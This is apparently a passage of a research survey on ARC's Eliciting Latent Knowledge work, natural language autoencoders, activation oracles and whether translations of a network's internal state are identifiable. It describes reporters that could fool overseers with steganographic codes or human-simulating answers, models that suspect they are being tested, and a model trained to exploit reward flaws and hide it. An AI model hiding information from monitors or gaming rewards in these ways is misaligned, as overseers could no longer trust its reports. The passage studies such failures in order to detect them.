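As with "Barack" and "Obama", simple facts about the data would be preferable to complicated ones, and "the model always behaves well" is about as complicated as the model itself. This answers Matolcsi's question about where to draw the line more clearly than ARC could in 2025, but it also makes the first step of the plan much more ambitious, as the reply acknowledged.

### From causes to estimates

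The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) describes a more concrete goal, which is to find algorithms that estimate a network's average output at least as accurately as running it on random inputs, using the same amount of computation. The algorithms must do this by analysing the network's structure, and may not assume that untested inputs resemble tested ones.

The advantage would be greatest for rare disasters. Suppose a disaster requires three independent events, each with a probability of one in a million. Its probability is 10⁻¹⁸, and estimating that by random sampling would take about 10¹⁸ samples. Someone who knew that the events were independent could estimate each event's probability separately, with about three million samples in total. Developers could then train a model to lower the estimated probability of disaster without waiting for one to occur in testing.

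*Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (Hilton, May 2026) reported success for a simple type of network with random weights. ARC's method does not run the network, yet for wide networks its estimates are more accurate than those from sampling. Hilton compared this to part of the base case in a proof by induction. The inductive step would be to extend the method to trained networks, which ARC expects to be much harder.

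This work moves away from the SmartVault. An estimate of how often a disaster detector will go off is useful only if the detector recognises disasters, and a clever enough model might fool it. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) still hopes to deal with that problem, partly by also adding every fact the model learns in training to the explanation. But *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), by the ARC researcher Mike Winer, lists mechanistic anomaly detection as an optional ingredient that is "mostly on the back burner". Nobody had turned it into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and Winer could not "even begin to articulate" how it would work, though some colleagues remained optimistic.

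In *Returning to ARC* (2026), written after he became ARC's executive director again, Christiano now describes the programme as two bets. The first is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely. The second is that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the phenomenon, which he thinks is less likely than not. He still believes that explanations would help developers train models on the *causes* of good-looking results, but he has spent little time on this lately because finding any explanations at all is probably the bottleneck.

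Others have become less interested in complete explanations. The interpretability team at the AI company Anthropic had long aimed to fully understand the mechanisms of neural networks. Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that the team had shifted its focus towards research likely to help with safety immediately or within six to 18 months. ARC's approach differs because its explanations are meant for algorithms to use, not people, but it too has yet to explain a large trained model.

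### The forecasts of 2021

In December 2021, Christiano gave a 50% chance that a worst-case solution exists and a 25% chance of major progress within a year. A year later, ARC had a new plan and a clearer list of what it lacked: an adequate definition of an explanation, a way to find one in a large model, and a finished method for using one to detect tampering. That is hard to count as major progress on ELK, though this outcome is consistent with a 25% forecast.

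The expectation of significant progress within six months on formalising explanations and checking outputs against them looks worse. More than three years later, Winer still could not say how the check would work. The main advance since then, the estimates for random networks, concerns a problem that ARC had not yet taken up in 2021.

The 50% forecast is harder to judge because it was about whether a solution exists, not when someone would find it. ARC has not found one. Christiano's later figures are for different claims, so they don't update the forecast. The 20% from 2022 was for a single conjecture about mechanisms, and in 2026 he gave ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. He thinks that if the programme fails, there is a significant probability that ARC will know within six to 12 months.

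## Reports from which a second model must rebuild the AI's state

ARC's later work doesn't use a reporter, but other researchers have kept trying to put a model's internal state into words. The most common prize-winning idea in the 2022 contest was to reward a reporter when its answers help a second model with a task such as guessing the predictor's activations. Four years later, researchers at Anthropic trained language models in nearly this way, so ARC's objections can now be compared with the results.

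### From varied answers to useful ones

Some entrants proposed a simpler reward, for answers that vary with the predictor's state. A simulator can earn this reward by using the state as a random seed to pick one of the stories that a person would consider possible. Its answers then change with the state while still fitting the footage and each other.

A reward for variety can even favour this reporter over the translator. Suppose a person watching some footage would find eight stories equally likely, but the first is true in 90% of such cases and the others equally share the remaining 10%. If a reporter picks among the eight at random, its answers contain three bits of information. The translator's answers contain only about 0.75 bits, because it usually reports the first story.

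Rewarding the reporter for useful information was meant to fix this. A second model uses the reporter's answers to perform a task, and the reporter gets a higher reward when the second model does well. In the most common version, the task is to guess the predictor's activations. Other entrants proposed having the second model predict later observations, or attack or defend the sensors. The second model might receive only a few answers, or it might question the reporter until it has a complete picture of the situation in human terms.

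The randomly chosen story contains information about the predictor's state, but in scrambled form. To use it, the second model would have to work out which states lead to story five, which could take an enormous amount of computation if the scrambling function is good enough. The answer "the diamond is in the robber's pack" is much easier to use because it immediately narrows down the variables that describe the pack and the pedestal. The Alignment Research Center therefore found the proposal most plausible when the second model has limited computing power.

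A person can't replace the second model, because if training rewarded answers that help a person predict the rest of the video, the simulator would do better than the translator. The simulator has access to the predicted video, so it can describe a world that works as the person expects and leads to exactly those pictures. Simulating someone who must match all the later footage takes more computation, but a builder who relies on that difference has to deal with the hybrid reporter from the section on penalties, which stops as soon as it has computed what people will believe.

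### Private codes

The second model learns alongside the reporter, so the two can develop a code. This is *steganography*, or hiding information in a text apart from its plain meaning. "The diamond is still there" and "the diamond remains there" mean the same thing, but the choice between them can convey one bit. An answer with 40 such choices can convey 40 bits about the predictor's activations while its plain meaning matches what a person would believe.

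The reporter can also encode information in its answers. People can't answer many questions with confidence, and the reporter can give any answer to these without contradicting a training label. In the example with eight stories, its choice of story could transmit three bits of some activation. Unlike a scrambled seed, this code is easy to decode. The Alignment Research Center considered such channels essentially always available, so it gave only honourable mentions to proposals that could be defeated this way.

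The prize-winning proposals included some defence against simple codes. One defence is to strip out differences of wording, or to ask only questions with a few possible answers. Another is to require the answers to be consistent, so that the reporter can't invent each one separately. The reporter then has to hide its message in its choice of a whole possible world, which may be very hard to do efficiently.

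The counterexample to these stronger proposals is a world with loose ends, which are facts that a reporter could describe in any way without creating an inconsistency. Events on the dark side of the Moon are an example, because they have almost no bearing on the vault. A builder can avoid questions about the Moon, but tampering creates loose ends much closer to the diamond. Once people think that someone may have interfered with the camera, the footage no longer settles what happened in the room. The reporter can then answer even "did anyone tamper with the camera?" either way, and training would favor the answer that transmits the most information.

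The Alignment Research Center accepted that this requires a further pessimistic assumption, that there is an efficient way to encode a message in the choice of a world and that a second model can read it. This is much less obvious than the possibility of encoding a message in the choice of synonyms.

### Making the predictor rely on human concepts

Victoria Krakovna, Vikrant Varma and Ramana Kumar won a prize for a design in which a second model must predict the rest of a video using only a reporter's answers to questions about the observations. The reporter sees the observations, and the second model learns which questions to ask. The reporter also trains on questions that people have answered, to keep its language close to theirs.

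In situations that people don't understand, a simulator's answers leave out facts that matter for the forecast. The translator's answers should lead to better forecasts if human concepts can express everything relevant that the predictor knows, which is a strong assumption. If an alien world model predicts better *because* it uses concepts that people lack, limiting it to answers to human questions will make its predictions worse, and ARC's rules require a method to predict about as well as the original.

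The forecasting model could also get around the restriction by asking "What was the input?" and doing all the work itself, or by developing a code with the reporter. The proposed remedies were penalties on long or highly variable answers, and another model trained to detect questions and answers that no human would produce. Penalizing variability discourages random changes of wording, but it does not prevent the harder codes, which use facts people can't check.

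A related proposal lets the predictor keep its own concepts but gives it help partway through a forecast. The reporter translates the predictor's state into the human model, another AI that is very good at inference in that model works on the problem, and the predictor then takes the result back. In a 90-step forecast, the predictor might do the first 30 steps, hand over the next 30, and do the last 30 itself. A reporter that passes on only what a person would conclude from the footage wastes the middle 30 steps, because the predictor has already had to work out those conclusions.

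The reporter could cheat by translating honestly while the predictor still needs help, then simulating a person once the questions begin. Training can prevent this by switching the human model from reasoning to answering at random times, so that the reporter can't predict which comes next.

It is harder to prevent a reporter from sending pictures. The reporter could compute what several extra cameras in the room would show and give the human model those views instead of translating the predictor's state. In training, the views would be accurate and very helpful. But a later theft might not show up on the imaginary cameras either. The human model would then have no more information than someone watching a screen, and the owners would be no better protected than if they had added real cameras.

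The Alignment Research Center described an even stranger way to use the human model's help. If the predictor needs the result of a long calculation, the reporter could describe a room with a computer in the corner running that calculation, and suggest that everything depends on its output. The human model would then spend its time working out the output. This would be very useful to the predictor, even though the description had almost nothing to do with the vault.

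Adam Jermyn and Nicholas Schiefer, and an entrant known as "P", won prizes for proposing to compress the predictor's state before passing it to the reporter. The compressed state should contain enough information to answer a large set of questions but not enough to reconstruct the observations. Without the observations, it would be hard for a reporter to infer what a person would believe.

But the compressor might simulate the person, working out how probable each combination of answers would seem to someone who had seen the footage, and then store a combination in the shortest possible code. That code would be smaller than any summary that allows for translation, because it would discard everything in the predictor's state that means nothing to people, but it would also preserve their mistakes.

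Such a code may be impossible to compute in practice. Twenty yes-or-no questions have about a million possible combinations of answers, and 100 questions have about 10³⁰, too many for a compressor to list. The Alignment Research Center acknowledged that compression seems to make cheating harder, and expected the best practical compressor to use something like translation in some places and something like human simulation in others.

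### Natural language autoencoders

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) built a system that closely resembles the contest's most popular proposal. An *autoencoder* is a model that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. Here the input is an activation vector, the list of numbers that a language model holds at one layer for one token (a word or part of a word), and the compressed form is a passage of ordinary English.

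The system uses three copies of the same language model. The researchers leave one unchanged and take activations from it. A second copy, the *verbaliser*, receives an activation and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The third, the *reconstructor*, reads only the description and tries to reproduce the activation. In ELK terms, the verbaliser is the reporter and the reconstructor is the second model that its reports must help. But the verbaliser writes open-ended descriptions instead of answering questions, and the researchers don't give it correct answers to learn from.

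Training reduces the average squared distance between the original activation and the reconstruction:

```
loss = E ‖h - AR(z)‖²
FVE  = 1 - loss / E ‖h - h_mean‖²
```

Here h is the activation, z is the description, AR(z) is the reconstructor's output, and E is an average over many activations and descriptions. The *fraction of variance explained*, or FVE, is one minus the ratio of the loss to the error from guessing the average activation every time. If that guess gives an error of 0.5 and the loss is 0.15, the FVE is 0.7. A perfect reconstruction gives an FVE of one.

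The reconstructor learns to predict activations from descriptions by ordinary regression. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement. It writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training makes those that led to better reconstructions more likely. A penalty discourages it from drifting too far from its original way of writing. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that the objective does not require the text to be readable, or to be related in meaning to what the activation represents.

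At first the verbaliser writes nonsense, because a language model has never had to read an activation as if it were a word. The researchers gave both models a *warm start*. They cut off passages of text at random points and asked Claude Opus 4.5 to describe what a language model would be thinking about there. They then trained the verbaliser to produce Claude's descriptions from the activations, and the reconstructor to produce the activations from the descriptions. This usually gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. Reinforcement learning then raised the FVE to between 0.6 and 0.8 in three Claude models.

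The warm start teaches the verbaliser something like human simulation. Claude sees the text but not the activation, so the verbaliser learns to write what an outside observer would guess. Only the later training rewards it for conveying anything the observer would miss.

### What the descriptions revealed

To test whether the descriptions were related to the model's behaviour, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, about someone who saw a carrot and had to grab it. At the end of that line, the verbaliser's description already mentioned a rabbit, the word the model would use to end the next line. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description and changed related words to match, such as "carrots" to "cheese". They ran both versions through the reconstructor, took the difference between the two activations, and added it to the model's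 own activation at the end of the first line.

With a strong enough change, the model stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit" and most often used "mouse" or "house". The intervention succeeded only about half the time, and some results were odd, including "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the activation entirely with the edited reconstruction had no effect on Opus 4.6.

Adding the word "mouse" to a description might just make a model more likely to write "mouse". In another test, the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, and the user asked for a random odd one. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number without mentioning the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions and again added the resulting difference to the model's activation, which made it much more likely to give an odd number. This is better evidence that the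 text captured a belief about the situation, because the edit didn't mention odd numbers or any particular answer. But the behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and apparently couldn't be reproduced through the public version of the model.

The descriptions also led researchers to a discovery they could check. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in other languages. In one case, the descriptions mentioned Russian long before the model began to write in Russian, and before the question contained any sensible clue. This made the researchers suspect that the training data contained translated questions paired with untranslated answers, and they later found such data.

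The findings closest to ELK concern whether a model believes that it is being tested. In one safety test, the model learns that an engineer who is going to replace it is having an affair, so it could blackmail him. Opus 4.6 declined to do so and wrote nothing about a test, but one of the descriptions of its state included the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

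Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports signs of such suspicions in 16% of cases in a test of destructive actions during coding, although the model never wrote them down. The figure was 26% for a standard set of programming problems and less than 1% for conversations with real users who had allowed Anthropic to use their data.

Nobody can check directly what the model believed, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether the measure changed when the belief probably did. It tended to fall when they rewrote the tests to be more realistic. It rose when they added a pattern of activations associated with being tested, and fell when they subtracted it. The measure can be compared across conditions, but 20% on it doesn't mean the model thought a test was 20% likely. The researchers read the descriptions of only 50 tokens in each transcript and counted the transcript if any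 of them showed a suspicion. In the blackmail test, this method missed even some suspicions that the model had written down.

Many specific statements in the descriptions are false. One description of the carrot couplet quoted the line "Wearing my white jacket, painting in the summer", which appeared nowhere in the text. In describing a passage about Korean historical records, the verbaliser named a source that the passage didn't mention. Claims about a passage's general theme were more often correct than claims about names or quotations, and claims that recurred over several tokens were more reliable than isolated ones.

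The rate of false claims about the text stayed roughly level throughout training, even as reconstruction improved. On average, removing a true claim from a description harmed the reconstruction more than removing a false one, but the difference was too noisy to identify individual mistakes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore read the descriptions for recurring themes and look for other evidence before accepting a particular claim. People can check claims about the text by reading it, but they have no comparable way to check claims about what the model was thinking.

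### Did the models develop a code?

ARC's simple counterexample seems to have occurred almost immediately. In early experiments without a warm start, some verbalisers began producing garbled text that was useless to people, yet the second model's reconstructions from it kept improving.

With the warm start, the descriptions remained readable, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden codes in the wording. They rephrased the descriptions, translated them into French and changed the order of the points. If the verbaliser had hidden information in particular English words or their order, these changes should have made the reconstructions much worse. The changes caused only small drops in FVE, and the drops didn't grow during training. The researchers still thought that enough further training would probably lead to steganography.

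These tests can detect a code that depends on wording, but not one that depends on content. If "the text is about a medieval Portuguese village" stands for a modern textile workshop, its French translation will stand for the same thing. A 2026 experiment on the small open model Qwen2.5-7B suggests that a second model can rebuild the AI's state very well from such descriptions.

Using Anthropic's published training code, the researchers trained one autoencoder normally. For another, they told Claude to write only false statements in the descriptions used for the warm start. A different Claude model then split the finished verbalisers' descriptions of 1,000 new passages into claims and judged how plausible each was, given the passage.

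| | Normal warm start | False warm start |
|---|---|---|
| FVE before reinforcement learning | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE after reinforcement learning | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims before | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims after | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The autoencoder that started with false statements eventually reconstructed activations almost as well as the normal one, even though 99.3% of its claims were implausible. Reinforcement learning made this autoencoder only slightly more truthful, and it made the normal one less truthful even as its reconstructions improved. In this experiment, a high fraction of variance explained (FVE) was not evidence that the claims were true.

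The training did remove some things that Claude had added. In one version, every description in the warm start ended by calling for the destruction of Carthage. The sentence disappeared from the verbaliser's output within 100 of about 780 rounds of training, presumably because it used up space without helping the reconstructor. When Claude worked a love of Carthage into its descriptions, fewer than 1% of the verbaliser's descriptions still mentioned the city after 200 rounds. The training therefore removes statements that carry no information, but nothing in it penalises false statements that still help the reconstructor.

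It isn't clear that the false claims amounted to a code. Even when Claude was supposed to write only falsehoods, it nearly always quoted the last words of the passage correctly, and those words may account for most of the reconstruction. An autoencoder whose warm start used only the last paragraph of each description, which deals with the final token, reached an FVE of 0.67 in a shorter run. The false claims may instead vary with the passage in a regular way that the reconstructor learns to interpret, which would be the kind of code that worried ARC.

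The experiment was also small, with one fairly old model and a fifth of the documents in Anthropic's comparable run. Even its normal autoencoder was much less truthful than the one for Opus 4.6. About 64% of the normal autoencoder's claims about themes were plausible, as were 28% of its claims about names and 24% of those about details. The judge also compared the claims with the passage rather than the activation, so an accurate description of the model's state would look implausible if the model had misread the passage. That can hardly explain a rate of 99.3%, but it means the percentages don't directly measure how faithful the descriptions are.

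These results support ARC's general point that rewarding reports for being useful to a second model does not select for truth. They also suggest that the reporter's starting point matters a great deal. ARC's argument leaves this out because it considers only which reporter has the lowest loss. With a sensible warm start and limited training, a verbaliser can remain fairly readable and sometimes informative, even though much worse solutions would earn the same reward.

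None of the experiments reproduces ARC's harder counterexample. The prize-winning proposals would have restricted the answers and checked them for consistency, while a natural language autoencoder may write hundreds of words containing contradictory claims. The false statements in the Qwen experiment were also about a text that people can read. A reporter that encoded information in claims about tampering, where nobody knows the right answer, would pass every test of truthfulness in these studies.

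### Whose knowledge is in the description?

Even a true and readable description may not come from the activation. The verbaliser is a language model with its own knowledge, so it may recover the input text from the activation and then write what it would have concluded from that text anyway. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) tested whether two earlier methods have this problem. Patchscopes inserts an activation into another prompt without extra training, while Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT) trains a model to answer questions about activations.

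Earlier researchers had evaluated these methods with questions such as which currency a country uses. Li and colleagues gave an ordinary language model the same questions and the original text, but no activations. With Llama-3.1-8B, it answered 64% correctly on average, the same as LIT and well above Patchscopes' 38%. With another small model, Ministral-8B, it did better than both. High scores on these questions are therefore weak evidence that a method has read anything from the model's internal state.

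The researchers also showed that the input text can be recovered, by training a separate model to reconstruct it from the activations at one layer. A language model that saw only this reconstruction answered the questions at least as well as LIT on four of the six sets. A verbaliser could likewise reconstruct the text internally and answer from that.

To separate the two models' knowledge, Li and colleagues invented people and taught one model facts about them, such as their countries and favourite foods. When these facts fitted the stereotypes suggested by the people's names, LIT correctly named 72% of the countries from the model's activations. When the researchers shuffled the facts among the people, LIT's accuracy fell to 3%, and the verbaliser's answers matched the original stereotypes better than the facts the model had learned. When the researchers invented the countries and foods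 too, both methods scored zero.

They then trained the verbaliser on the invented facts as well, using a version with at most ten possible answers to each question. LIT averaged about 24% correct. But it still scored about 27% when the activations came from a model that had not been trained on the facts. If it had reported only what that model had learned, it should have scored zero. These scores are low, and some correct answers will be lucky guesses because there were so few options, but the scores give no sign that the other model's knowledge made any difference.

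The failure resembles human simulation, except that the verbaliser uses its own beliefs instead of a person's. A reporter built this way could describe what it would itself conclude from the vault's footage and miss what the predictor had worked out.

Li and colleagues' results don't transfer directly to natural language autoencoders, which must describe an activation well enough for another model to rebuild it. They also used models with only eight billion parameters, and mostly tested them on answering questions. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that a language model with access to the full text would probably do well on all five tests they used to measure progress in training. Their experiments on whether a model suspects it is being tested provide better evidence. Adding a pattern to the activations changed the descriptions even in tests where the model wrote nothing about its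 suspicions, so the verbaliser must have picked up something that wasn't in the original question.

An auditing exercise shows how hard it is to tell the two sources apart. Anthropic trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit supposed flaws in the system that scored its answers, for example by adding chocolate to recipes, and to hide this. The model had learned about these flaws from documents describing an invented Oxford study. An AI auditor then tried to find the common motive behind the model's strange habits. Anthropic reports that auditors with an autoencoder succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts without seeing the training data, compared with less than 3% for auditors without one.

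But the verbaliser began as a copy of the model under investigation, so it had learned about the invented study too. It may have read the motive from the activations, or it may have recognised the chocolate and supplied the rest from memory. This hardly matters for the auditor, since the knowledge is in the suspect model's weights either way. It matters more for ELK, because the owners of the vault need to know what the predictor has inferred about the diamond today, and a copy can't provide that from its memory of how such robberies usually go.

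### Activation oracles

Researchers have also trained models like LIT's to answer any question about an activation, and call them *activation oracles*. An oracle is closer than an autoencoder to the reporter that ARC described in 2021, because it reads internal states and answers questions in plain language. Like that reporter, it has to be trained on examples where somebody knows the correct answer, and developers have to hope that it generalises beyond them.

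Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used their verbalisers as a starting point for such oracles. The resulting oracles did better than one trained directly from Opus 4.6, but additional reinforcement learning did not consistently help. A simpler method, which first trains a model to reproduce the words just before the activation, was often about as good and took less computation. This slightly weakens the hope that autoencoders learn to read a model's thoughts, because the simpler method rewards only recovering the input.

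The oracles' scores changed by up to ten percentage points when the researchers reworded a question. The oracles could also be confidently wrong. When the researchers asked one about a model's answer to a query on bypassing electronic locks, it invented an explanation about memorable brand names. A direct question makes such errors harder to notice, because it suggests what a plausible answer would look like. If someone asks whether the model thinks a user is Russian, an oracle can guess, so an autoencoder that mentions Russian without being asked provides stronger evidence.

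Autoencoders also have limits when a model's concepts differ from human ones. An FVE of 0.6 to 0.8 leaves 20% to 40% of the variation in the activations unexplained, and nobody knows how much of that matters. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think some information may be impossible to put into words, such as the hidden trigger for a behaviour that someone has planted in a model. All their experiments used models trained largely on human text, whose activations should be the easiest to describe in human language.

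Demand for these methods is growing because models are doing more of their reasoning without writing it down. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, which makes monitors that read activations more urgent. But natural language autoencoders take too much compute to monitor everything a model does. A verbaliser writes about 500 tokens for every activation, so reading a 10,000-token transcript in full would take about five million tokens.

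## Whether a correct translation exists and can be identified

Every method so far has looked for a function that translates the predictor's variables into human ones, on the assumption that a correct function exists. It may not. Even if it does, several functions might fit the evidence equally well, and people might not know when they had found the correct one. These problems need different remedies. More labels can help people choose between candidate functions, but they don't help when a predictor's variable has no human equivalent.

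### What would make a translation correct

Christiano and colleagues picture the correct translation as two steps. The predictor makes good forecasts, so its variables must correspond in some way to reality. Human variables correspond to reality too, since people also predict a good deal of what happens around them. The direct translator should combine the two correspondences:

```
predictor's variables → reality → human variables
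```

In a footnote, they admit they have "no precise way to specify" what these functions should do, or even a general reason to expect the functions to exist. They think a better philosophical account of the relationship might lead to a solution to ELK, but they aren't sure a solution requires one.

ARC's research method lets them start without a formal definition of the problem, because the breaker can test proposed methods on cases where the honest answer is clear, such as the gliders in the Game of Life. If a method survived all such cases, the breaker could move on to cases where the right answer was unclear. Christiano and colleagues don't expect a formal definition before someone solves the problem, and until then they leave the final decision to human judgement.

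Some human concepts can be translated correctly even when the AI's model contains nothing like them. In the earlier example of an AI that represents the world as fields, suppose someone replaces the chair one tiny piece at a time between 7:05 and 7:06. People may disagree about whether it is still the same chair, but their explanation for why it looks the same, that nothing has happened to it, is false either way. The translator can correctly identify this explanation as false without having any variable for chairs.

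The miasma case is harder because the human theory is wrong. Suppose ten people catch flu at a party and their friends blame miasma. ARC's intuition is that an AI that knows about viruses should say miasma was present, because something real made the guests fall ill together and people use the word for that kind of thing. Suppose instead that a terrorist finds the guest list and poisons everyone on it. The friends would blame miasma again, but this time the AI should say there was none, because the pattern of illness is the same only by coincidence.

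These answers amount to translating "miasma" as "whatever usually makes people fall ill together". That translation is reasonable, but it helps little with a question about a foul-smelling cellar where nobody has fallen ill, because the human concept combines bad air and disease, which the AI's model separates. ARC left such cases out of narrow elicitation because of this vagueness.

A concept such as a ghost may have no counterpart in the AI's world model, which would leave nothing to translate. Some labellers might be confident that their grandmother's ghost is content whenever the family has lit incense for her. A reporter could fit their labels by working out what the family believes, or by reporting whether anyone lit incense. Neither would tell them anything about a ghost. Friedl and colleagues ask what it would mean to answer honestly about a variable that maps to nothing in one's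 own world model. They avoid the problem by assuming that the developers and the AI agree on the variables.

### Who decides how to carry a concept across?

Wentworth is fairly optimistic about finding correspondences in general, as long as the method is allowed to report failure. It would return a function of the AI's variables for "tree" but an error for "ghost", which is much better than a confident wrong answer. He believes different minds tend to form the same widely useful concepts, and if so, he expects such errors to be fairly rare.

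If the reporter could return an error when a question had no translation, the SmartVault's owners could reject any plan for which the question about the diamond produced an error, just as they would reject a plan that led to a theft. This precaution would rule out few plans if errors were rare. But if the predictor were so alien that every plan produced an error, the owners could never use the SmartVault.

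Demski objected to imposing any such method from outside. He thought an AI should follow people's own standards for revising their concepts instead of a general rule for matching models. He illustrated this with a harder version of Wentworth's ghost example. Suppose someone's whole moral outlook, including their reasons for being honest and for not murdering relatives, rests on keeping their ancestors' ghosts happy. If they learned that there were no ghosts, they would no longer know what to do, and they wouldn't trust their first reaction. An AI that deleted the ghosts from its account of their values, or substituted the nearest real thing, would have settled a question that they needed time and perhaps help to think about.

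A reader thought this case was contrived. Most of what people care about, such as protecting their families, doesn't depend on believing in ghosts, so it would still guide them after they stopped. The same is probably true of most beliefs that people give up, though giving up a few of them does mean giving up much else.

Demski applied the same reasoning to people's *priors*, the probabilities they assign before they see the evidence. Suppose an AI has exactly the right values but believes the Moon is made of blue cheese. Its plans may look terrible to the person it is helping, who has no reason to share that belief. Demski therefore wanted the AI to start from the person's prior as well as their values. He argued that this would lose nothing, because if the person should trust a machine-learned model after seeing the evidence, an AI that starts from the same prior should too. He meant the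 prior people would endorse on reflection, since their actual beliefs are often badly wrong.

Wentworth agreed that there is no obviously correct way to handle the errors, but still thought a general method could find the matches. His position seems to be enough for narrow elicitation, because the vault's owners want to know where the diamond is and don't need a theory of how they would revise their concept of a diamond. Demski's objection matters more once someone uses the answers to give an AI goals, because the AI may then change the world in ways that force people to revise their concepts.

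### Many translations of the same network

Statisticians call something *identifiable* if the data and the assumptions determine it uniquely. Complete uniqueness is usually too strict a requirement. *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) points out that reordering the objects in a model or rescaling its variables can leave the mechanisms it describes unchanged. A more sensible requirement is that any two models that fit the evidence differ only in ways that don't matter. For reporters, this means that any two that fit the evidence give the same answers to the questions people want to ask. The direct translator and the human simulator fail this test because they fit the same labels but disagree about the hidden theft.

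Collecting more data of the same kind doesn't help. *From Generalist to Specialist Representation* (2026) notes that without identifiability, even infinite data and computation can't guarantee that a learned representation reflects the truth. The paper also gives some grounds for hope, because identifying only the part of a representation that a task requires takes weaker assumptions than identifying all of it, and the vault's owners may need to identify only one variable.

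Even a shared ontology wouldn't guarantee uniqueness. Friedl and colleagues assume that the developers and the AI agree on the variables and that each question refers clearly to one of them, which makes translation trivial. They still prove that a training strategy that doesn't favour some robustly capable agents over others can't be guaranteed to produce an honest one, even if the evaluations during training are always correct.

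Mathematical logic suggests a further reason for doubt, because it treats a sentence as true or false only under an interpretation, which specifies what the words refer to. "The diamond is in the room" can be true whether "diamond" refers to the predictor's variables for diamonds or to its variables for eggs.

One critic of ARC's approach applied this point to reporters. Suppose developers could guarantee an honest translator, one that links human words to parts of the predictor and never misreports what the predictor's state implies under those links. Training would still select whatever links make the labelled answers true. When two people work out a translation between their languages, each can object if the other gets it wrong, but a predictor can't, so feedback comes only from the human side.

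A wrong link can easily fit the labels by luck. Suppose a predictor has a million yes-or-no features, each on or off at random, and people have labelled ten cases. The chance that a given feature matches all ten labels is one in 1,024, so about 977 features will match by luck. With 30 labels, probably none will. But a reporter may also combine features. There are about 500 billion pairs, and with 30 labels, the rule "exactly one of these two features is on" will match by luck for about 466 of them. People therefore need more labels when the links may be more complicated.

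More labels remove coincidences like these, because a rule that fits by luck soon gets a new case wrong. But they don't remove a reporter that chooses its links afresh for each question. This reporter first works out what a person would answer, then searches for an interpretation of the predictor's state that makes the answer true. Kurt Gödel's completeness theorem implies that any consistent set of sentences in first-order logic, a standard formal language for mathematics, has an interpretation that makes them all true. A large predictor would contain plenty of material for building one.

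The resulting reporter is honest in the critic's sense, but it gives the same answers as the human simulator. Developers could exclude it by requiring the same links for every question and input. Many fixed sets of links would fit, however, and to choose between them developers would again need penalties on size and running time.

### Finding any algorithm in any network

Interpretability researchers face a similar choice when they try to work out what algorithm a network uses. In one popular approach, *causal abstraction*, they look for a map between the network's activations and the variables of a proposed algorithm. They then test the algorithm by replacing the activations mapped to one variable with those from a different input and checking whether the network's output changes as the algorithm predicts.

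Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the map can be arbitrarily complicated, any algorithm for the task matches the network perfectly, so this test can't distinguish between such algorithms. The proof assumes that the possible inputs can be listed one by one, as texts can, and that every layer preserves all the information in the input. For each possible output, every layer must also have some state that leads to it. Finally, the network must solve the task and have enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's steps.

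Roughly speaking, a powerful enough map can recover the whole input from the activations, run the algorithm itself, and then choose new activations that make the network produce the algorithm's output. The researchers then attribute the algorithm to the network, even though the map ran it.

The experiments went further than the theorem because they included networks that couldn't do the task. In one task, a language model reads that Juana and Kristi found a mango and that Kristi gave it to someone, and has to supply the name "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one internal variable, which records whether the giver is the first or second person named. Sutter and colleagues found maps that matched this algorithm perfectly to untrained models with random weights. They also matched it, less accurately, to small trained models that had never learned the task.

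If researchers can find a variable for "who gave the mango" in a random network, they could also find one for "the diamond is in the room" in a predictor that has no representation of diamonds. Unlike these maps, a reporter doesn't change the predictor's activations, so the theorem doesn't directly apply to ELK. But it is a reason to be cautious about any test that lets the translation do unlimited computation.

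Two results were encouraging. Linear maps came close to a perfect match only in the fully trained model, so their success roughly followed the model's own. The complicated maps failed on sentences with names that were not in their training data, which suggests that they had partly memorised the answers. Sutter and colleagues are inclined to prefer the linear maps but can't justify the preference formally, and even linear maps sometimes matched the algorithm more accurately than the network performed the task. Testing on new names also requires knowing the right answers for them.

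In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) used networks small enough to let them list the possible explanations. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is on. They then looked for parts of the network that could compute it alone, and for ways to read each neuron in those parts as a logical operation.

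One invented neuron is enough to show how two readings can arise. Suppose that it simply adds up its inputs.

| First input | Second input | Activation | Read as "at least one is on" | Read as "both are on" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | 0 | No | No |
| Off | On | 1 | Yes | No |
| On | Off | 1 | Yes | No |
| On | On | 2 | Yes | Yes |

Drawing the line between "no" and "yes" at 0.5 gives the first reading, and drawing it at 1.5 gives the second. Both fit the activations perfectly. A network could also use either reading to compute "exclusive or", which is true when at least one input is on but not both.

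In a trained network of this kind, Méloux and colleagues found 85 parts that computed the function perfectly. These had an average of about 536 consistent readings each, for a total of 45,543 explanations. When they started instead with two candidate algorithms, they found 159 ways to locate them in the network. As they enlarged the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations of the first kind rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one.

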